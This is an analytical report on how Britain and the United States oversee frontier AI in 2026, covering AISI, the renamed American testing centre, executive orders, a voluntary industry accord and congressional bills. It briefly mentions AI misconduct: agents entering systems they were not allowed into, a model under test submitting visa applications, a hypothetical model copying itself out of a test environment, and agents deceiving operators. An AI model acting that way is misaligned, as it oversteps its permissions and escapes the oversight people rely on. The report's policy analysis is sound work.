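Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other select committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. He read out AISI's conclusion and told the MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but added that it was not "all doom". A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

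Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who settle policy on behalf of the whole Cabinet, so it can get departments to agree and decide that the government will introduce a bill. It has no legal power over companies, and a later prime minister can abolish it as easily as Burnham created it. The committee continues a trend of moving AI closer to the centre of government. Burnham had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

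The Budget had also added £500 million to the £200 million in the last spending review. The new money will pay for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. The Prime Minister's Office gave no separate figure for AISI.

### The law at home

The only legislation Burnham promised on 30 November to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already near the end of its passage. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The government planned one more amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's new rules should cover government services. The attack on the pensions department had made it awkward that the rules might not cover them.

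How far the bill will affect AI developers is less clear. On 19 October, a week after Narayan said ministers were considering changes, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a modest purpose, which was to let the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (delegated rules) would follow a consultation with industry.

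Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what seems to be the same amendment in far more alarming terms. On her reading, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith objected that the government had introduced all this at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to debate it.

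The article is an opinion piece by a critic, and a power that depends on later rules may do little for years. The Prime Minister's Office didn't mention AI developers when it summarised the bill on 30 November. Still, if Smith is right, the bill could close part of the access gap for models that essential services use. It would do so through cyber security law, with little of the public argument about acceptable risk that the committee wanted. It would not create a general duty to show AISI a frontier model before release, since a developer with no customers in the covered sectors could stay outside the bill.

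### The G20 plan and the voluntary offers

Burnham's larger ambition is an international agreement on AI. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where their leaders will meet that November. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

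AISI's role in this goes beyond testing. Before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, it is to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. Other countries might base their laws on these standards, so AISI could have some influence abroad even though it has no powers in the UK.

Several of these guardrails closely match the gaps the committee identified. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on incident reporting and independent checks, neither of which British law requires of frontier developers. It is reasonable to start abroad because the American and Chinese governments can give orders to the companies that matter most, and companies have less to gain by avoiding one country if the rules are common. But G20 leaders make political agreements, which don't bind companies. Even if they adopted the whole compact, each country would still need a law to enforce it, and in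 Britain Parliament would have to pass that law. The business committee wants a convention, which would bind the states that ratified it, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

The timetable is also slow given the danger AISI described. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timeline might shift dramatically, based on his first four months in office.

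In the meantime, he asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to call the head of OpenAI. A company can legally refuse AISI's help, though it may face uncomfortable questions from the prime minister.

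### The government's case against a frontier AI law

The government has not committed to a frontier AI bill, and in December it moved further away from one. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a new law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm. When more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the government called that the wrong approach too, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

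Reynolds's main worry was that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. British companies would then have to compete without the best tools, and the people defending hospitals and banks would lack models that attackers elsewhere might have. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

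Those figures make the danger look real but fairly small. The European Union has a binding AI law, yet it and Britain differ by four percentage points, and other European laws may explain some of that. Britain's 7% arose without any frontier AI law. A strict licensing system could have a larger effect than the European law has had so far, so Reynolds may be right about some bills. His case is weaker against a narrow bill that requires access for testing and prompt reports of incidents.

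He also argued that no single country could pass such a law alone. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because South Korea, a smaller market than Britain, already has a binding evaluation provision for companies that build models. If he meant that one country can't control the global race between American and Chinese developers, he was plainly right, but a law can be useful without doing that. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

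More specifically, officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, according to Constantin, who cites The Guardian. Early access gives ministers more time to prepare for findings such as AISI's recent one that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is supposed to protect this access, but officials evidently doubt that companies or the White House would care about the distinction between two British public bodies. They may be right. However, AISI lost access for 17 days in the autumn, when Britain had neither a regulator nor a law, so keeping everything voluntary doesn't guarantee access either.

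## United States: how the White House reshaped the federal testing centre

The American counterpart of AISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress has never established it in law, so a president or commerce secretary can rename it and add or remove duties without a vote.

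The centre was renamed in 2025 and given new tasks, but most of its testing continued. The larger change came in 2026, when the White House set up new arrangements for overseeing frontier models without giving the centre a clear role in them.

### An institute built on promises

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. It can direct how officials use powers they already have, but only Congress can give them new ones. Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the institute.

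Biden's order built on voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to require developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to hand over the results of their own safety tests. The institute's testing was separate and always depended on the developers' consent.

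OpenAI and Anthropic gave that consent in August 2024, when each signed an agreement to let the institute test major new models before and after release, and to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. By the end of the year, the institute and AISI had jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. This was fast for an institute that had started the year with almost no staff, but no federal law required either company to continue.

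### What the 2025 renaming changed

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the duty to report large training runs ended with it. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump's own order of 2026 brought back some similar tasks.

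The institute survived because its existence didn't depend on the order, but no statute protected it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of its name and presented the new CAISI as a break with censorship and regulation.

Its tasks changed less than that suggests. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still tested models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign models and look for hidden weaknesses in them, and to help resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judging them less capable and less secure than American ones.

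Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI further work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes one example, a proposed centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. CAISI was to help lead it with the Department of Homeland Security and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. On paper, CAISI had at least as much to do as the institute it replaced. Much the same had happened at AISI four months earlier.

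The institute had been part of a wider policy in which the government collected information from developers by law and tested their models by agreement. After January 2025, developers were no longer legally required to provide that information, which left CAISI with only the voluntary testing agreements.

### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the administration had become more worried about frontier models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the shift to Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern.

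Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after a postponement in May. An earlier draft would have asked developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

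The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump told several departments to do two things within 60 days. They were to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would work roughly like this:

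1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is likely to count as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to give organisations such as the operators of critical infrastructure time to strengthen their defences.

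The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could see it from 30 January, two months before the public. A developer with no trusted partners would presumably count back from the public release.

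The order does not name CAISI. The treasury, defence and homeland security departments lead the work, and they must consult the commerce secretary and several other officials. Washington Technology reported that the final text made a small concession to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by having the secretary act through NIST's director. But the NSA makes the most important decision, and the benchmarks are classified.

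The framework also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still ask to test the model under its own agreements, but it would have no more power to require a test than it had in 2024.

The departments' deadline was 1 August. The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether the centre runs any of the tests. They also can't tell whether the government has agreed a procedure with the companies for handling a serious danger found on the twenty-ninth day, or is relying on informal contact.

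### A new word and an accord

On 29 September Trump hosted leaders of the big technology companies at the White House, where he signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the preferred term in federal documents and communications, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

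The new term is confusing because researchers already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, while the order applies it to AI in general. It also has limited legal effect, because statutes still refer to artificial intelligence and a president can't amend them by order.

The centre had taken its third name by 12 October, changing from CAISI to CAISSI. The change seems to have followed from the new vocabulary and, unlike the 2025 renaming, came with no reported new mission. The more important changes that autumn concerned who managed the staff.

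The other document of 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers what companies should do. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Other accounts name SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

The signers promised four layers of protection: technical controls on their models, an internal team to monitor safety, independent audits, and oversight by the company's board. One aim of the controls is to stop models from entering systems they aren't supposed to, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The issue was pressing because AI agents had entered such systems that summer.

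*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the government's approach to AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would lead it. Clayton is its chair, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs.

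The Force took its first action within days. After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications to the State Department, the Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The instruction resembles the incident reporting that the British business committee wanted Parliament to make compulsory. The Force could act in a week because it didn't need a vote, but for the same reason it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the instruction.

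The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 if the period began that day. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The report will assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

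These are very close to the subjects the centre exists to study. It has tested models for cyber and biological risks since 2024, and its staff could presumably have contributed a lot to such a report. They still may, but the Force gave the lead to the council.

### External auditors by 31 December

The September accord set no deadlines. The Force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting in early December, and the White House published them on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

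Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to check the company against. Because each company will set its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company met all of them even if they were too weak to prevent a serious accident.

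Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but American law requires public companies to have an audit, the same accounting standards apply to all of them, and a separate board inspects the auditing firms and can punish them. The accord provides for auditors but has no such legal requirement, common standard or inspecting board. The centre would be a natural choice to write the standard or check the auditors' methods, but none of the five published commitments gives it a role.

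Still, the dates are an improvement on September. Within a month, anyone will be able to ask six named companies who their auditor is, and any company that can't answer will embarrass both itself and the White House.

### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

A developer that refuses to take part in any of this breaks no federal rule on AI testing. In section 3(c) of the June order, Trump stated that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order's binding instructions apply to federal agencies, which must improve their own cyber defences. Trump also directed prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime.

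This protection for developers covers only what the section itself authorises, so officials can still use any powers that other laws give them. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If officials began to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory, a company couldn't sue for breach of the order, though it could challenge them under some other law.

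In September 2026, the National Cyber Director's office made a request that cut AISI off from new models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly both complied. Companies had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because the government had blocked Anthropic's releases to foreigners earlier that year.

The government can put pressure on a developer in several ways, including by restricting exports of sensitive technology and by choosing what it buys as a large customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) records that Trump used the second power in July 2025, when he stopped federal agencies from using AI models he considered ideologically biased. A company that declined the 30-day review might lose nothing, but its lawyers would have to advise it without having seen how the government responds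 to a refusal.

So both common descriptions of the American system are partly right. The June order does not require approval, and a developer could lawfully release a covered model without telling anyone. But in practice, the few companies with the most capable models have sometimes needed the government's agreement to release them to particular users, especially foreign ones. There is much less evidence that they generally need it to release models to the American public.

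Informal approval lacks the safeguards that a licensing statute could provide. Under a statute, the developer would know the test in advance, get a decision by a fixed date and be able to appeal. The public could find out that officials had approved a model and perhaps why. When approval depends on a private conversation, officials can delay a release for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as keeping an ally waiting. They can also let a dangerous model through without having to explain their decision.

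### Who the centre's staff answer to

In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 8 November. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company about a body that inspects it. The centre's budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

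Most seriously, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the AP's report doesn't name the office.

An earlier report makes the story more plausible and suggests who might be involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, reported by the technology news site The Information, to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time it was losing its director. Cairncross's office later made the September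 request about AISI.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to act in the public's interest. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

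The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". The statement did not address whether staff were reporting to the White House or who could change their findings.

The Associated Press called the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but only custom made it independent. A president is entitled to direct such a unit, and Burnham did something similar by moving AISI into the Cabinet Office. The British move was public, however, and AISI still publishes its results. Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the American centre's findings, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't rule this out, because they can't compare what its scientists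 found with what officials later announce.

### The case for working with companies

The administration's main argument is that the United States leads in AI because it leaves developers alone. In the June order, Trump attributed the country's position to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Vice President JD Vance similarly praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the September event, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

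Cooperation has practical advantages too. As in Britain, companies may share more with officials who can't fine them. The NSA can show a developer classified test results that would be hard to discuss in an open regulatory hearing. Voluntary arrangements are also quick. The White House went from an accord with no dates to a set of deadlines in less than ten weeks, and few bills move through Congress that fast.

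Critics respond that the government is trusting an industry to police itself and hasn't explained how it will check. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, and contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. The December deadlines partly address the criticism, but they leave the checking to auditors hired by the companies.

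The administration's conduct also weakens its case. It told companies to report rogue behaviour, asked two of them to withhold models from an ally and stopped one from releasing models to foreigners. A regulator might do the same, and these actions suggest that officials didn't think cooperation alone was enough. In practice, the alternative to regulation has been a good deal of intervention without published rules. The argument about speed is stronger, since a statute written in 2024 would probably not have anticipated Mythos. But Congress could address that by leaving the technical thresholds to delegated rules.

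### What the Federal Trade Commission can do that the centre can't

A statute can give an agency the power to demand documents and testimony. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

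The commission could do this without a new AI law because the Federal Trade Commission Act already forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the commission demand documents and testimony from companies it is investigating. If a company refuses, the commission can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and a company that defies the order risks punishment for contempt. The centre can ask for the same documents but cannot force a company to provide them.

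The commission's powers could give the September accord some legal force. The commission has long treated a company's false public promises, for example about privacy, as a deceptive practice. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the commission would have an obvious case. A case against a company that missed a deadline it had agreed with the White House would be harder to bring, because the commission would need to show that this misled consumers.

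The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes make a company delete the technology itself. In a 2021 settlement Everalbum, which made a photo app, agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' photos. But the commission usually acts after something has gone wrong, and an investigation can take years. It has no general power to examine a frontier model before release, and its lawyers lack the centre's expertise in testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

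Although the commission was established by statute, it is also tied to the White House, because its chairman is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The statute does give the commission the power to compel a company to answer.

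## United States: what Congress has proposed for the testing centre

Congress could pass a statute that sets out the testing centre's job and lets it compel companies to cooperate, as the Federal Trade Commission's statute already does for that agency. Members of both parties have proposed bills for the centre since 2024, but none had become law by early December 2026. The early bills would have made the centre permanent without giving it any power over developers. The newest would put government testers inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary stop a release.

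### Money, authority and questions

Congress can change what the centre does without regulating AI. The most direct way is through appropriations, the yearly acts that let agencies spend money. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $10 million is a ceiling, so the Commerce Department could lawfully spend less.

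An authorisation is a separate statute that creates a body or programme, lists its functions and often names a sum that Congress may later appropriate, but it provides no money. Congress could authorise $100 million a year for the centre and then appropriate only $10 million. The centre currently has an appropriation but no authorising statute, so it can pay its staff but has little protection from the president.

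Congressional committees can also oversee the centre by holding hearings, requesting documents and issuing subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or testify. In August 2026 members took a much milder step, asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Oversight can't change the law, but officials behave differently when they expect to explain themselves in public.

### The two bills of 2024

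In 2024 the Senate and the House each had a bill to put the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law. The Senate's was the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, and the House's was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared the two in *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) and slightly preferred the Senate bill.

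The Senate bill had more detail on testing and standards than the House bill. It would also have set up a testbed, a shared facility where government, laboratories and companies could look for weaknesses in AI systems. It allowed 30 special appointments until 2035 but provided no money, although it would have created a foundation that could accept donations to support NIST, the centre's parent agency. The House bill had no testbed, allowed 15 appointments until 2029 and set aside $10 million for fiscal 2025. The Future of Life Institute thought such a centre needed 50 to 75 people, and pointed out that Britain had given its own institute far more money.

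The Senate bill had also acquired some provisions that had little to do with testing. It barred China from its proposed international alliance until American officials reported that China was meeting its trade commitments. A committee amendment would have required the president to forbid federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, such as designing AI to be equitable. Establishing the institute in law would make it harder for a president to remove, but would also prevent a director from removing such restrictions if they disagreed with them.

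Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the commerce secretary was free to rename the institute and rewrite its tasks that June.

### Should regulators be able to use what the centre learns?

The House bill of 2024 would have barred the federal government and the states from using information that a company gave NIST under the bill to regulate that company.

The argument for the clause is that, as in Britain, companies may share more with officials who can't punish them. American aviation works partly on this principle. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses them, may not use the reports to punish them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly limits how the government can use data on cyber threats that companies share with it. The clause also suited the centre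 because it had access only to what companies agreed to share.

The Future of Life Institute wanted the provision removed. The institute argued that the centre was meant partly to help the government understand dangerous capabilities, and that officials who found one should be free to decide whether to intervene. It thought the bill's other protections for companies' proprietary interests were enough.

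The clause would create a practical problem if, for example, a developer gave the centre records showing that an unreleased model had copied itself out of a test environment. Even if the centre's staff thought the model was unsafe and a state regulator had the power to delay it, the regulator would have to build its case from other evidence, which may not exist outside the company. If the regulator did find some, the company's lawyers could argue that it only knew where to look because of the protected records. A cynical company might even hand over its most awkward evidence early to protect it from use by regulators.

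Both precedents are narrower than the House clause. The aviation protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the cybersecurity law lets the government use shared data to inform some rules on securing computer systems. A version for AI could protect reports of near misses while leaving officials free to act on an imminent danger. It would also make sense to protect only information that companies volunteer. The argument that protection encourages candour is much weaker when the law requires companies to report, and most of the serious bills of 2026 would require that.

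### A statutory centre in exchange for state law

Early in 2026, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored a bill (S 3952) to put the centre into law and have it develop voluntary standards for testing AI. Its aims were similar to those of the 2024 bills.

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary model reviews, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was far more ambitious than the order, but it was a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill, according to a commentary by LawAI,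 a legal research group.

The draft would have established the centre by statute and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Its text on the centre came from a 2026 version of the old Senate bill, under which the commerce secretary appoints the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The statute would have protected the centre from abolition much more than from political direction. If the White House wanted the centre's staff to report to it informally, as two former officials say has happened, a director chosen by a member of the president's cabinet would find it hard to refuse. A legal duty to publish test results would probably protect the centre's independence more than permanent status alone.

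The duties on companies would apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it assessed and managed catastrophic risk, including risk from models it used only internally. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million a day. A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, which is most of the revenue of a company just above the threshold but less than 1% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. The duties would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that had a dangerous model but nothing to sell yet.

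According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the centre would have received reports of serious incidents and would also have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check the developers. Its staff would have spent less time testing models than they do now and more time deciding who was competent to check them.

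In return, the states would lose some of their power. Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from legislating on a whole subject. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards. Roll Call noted that the draft drew no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. The effect on a state legislature is much the same, since the state could help enforce the federal standards but couldn't set tougher ones.

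A reasonable argument for this is that a developer trains a model once for the whole country, so if states disagree about how to train it, the company has to follow the strictest rules or try to meet incompatible demands. State rules on use don't create this problem, because a hospital in Texas can follow Texas rules without affecting anyone in Ohio. The three-year limit would also have forced Congress to return to the subject.

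Preempting state AI laws drew opposition from advocacy groups and within Congress. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules the most a state could require, rather than the least. He argued partly that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

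OpenAI had published a similar proposal the day before the draft came out. It proposed that Congress copy recent state laws into federal law, preempt the states, and build up the centre as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The centre would also measure how far AI systems were improving themselves. This would give companies one set of rules and a competent federal tester, which many safety advocates want too. They disagree about whether states should give up the freedom to go further in return.

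### The committee vote

On 25 June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a much smaller Obernolte bill, which would put the centre into law without preempting any laws. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and a president could no longer change the name alone.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million over six years. The draft Obernolte had published with Trahan proposed $300 million over three years. He told the committee that $20 million was "insufficient" for the work the bill assigned. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to remove the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

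Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's later progress. So only the cheaper version got through a committee. Even $100 million would have been only an authorisation, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

### From voluntary standards to a power to block

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier safety part of their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors of another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, planned to introduce it the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require developers to build the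 means to do so, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a serious cyber incident involving its own models.

By September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a third department, Energy, to run a testing programme for advanced AI. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Together, these bills would give similar work to three departments that operate very differently. Trahan defended the choice of the Commerce Department because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security agencies. That is a fair point in principle, but the centre's recent silence weakens it.

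The Senate was working on its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a negotiators' draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said the next day that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on an AI bill, but they had not released its text.

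Two days after Stan's article, consumer, safety and family groups sent Senate leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published. They demanded, at a minimum, safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and no federal ceiling on state law. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. Their demand about standards addresses the weak point of the June draft, which would have had each company write its own framework.

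Also in September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill that would give the government access to models 45 days before release. That period was not extreme compared with the 30 days in Trump's June order, but a statute, unlike the order, would stay in place until Congress repealed it.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. It had no legislative text, but it went well beyond the voluntary standards she had sponsored a few months earlier. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including safeguards against agents escaping their test environments. The government and outside groups would then carry out "continuous" testing of the models, and independent auditors would check compliance.

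A committee aide on Senator Maria Cantwell's staff suggested that government experts with security clearances might test whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon, while private testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide told Roll Call that penalties would be decided later and could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

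### Anthropic's draft

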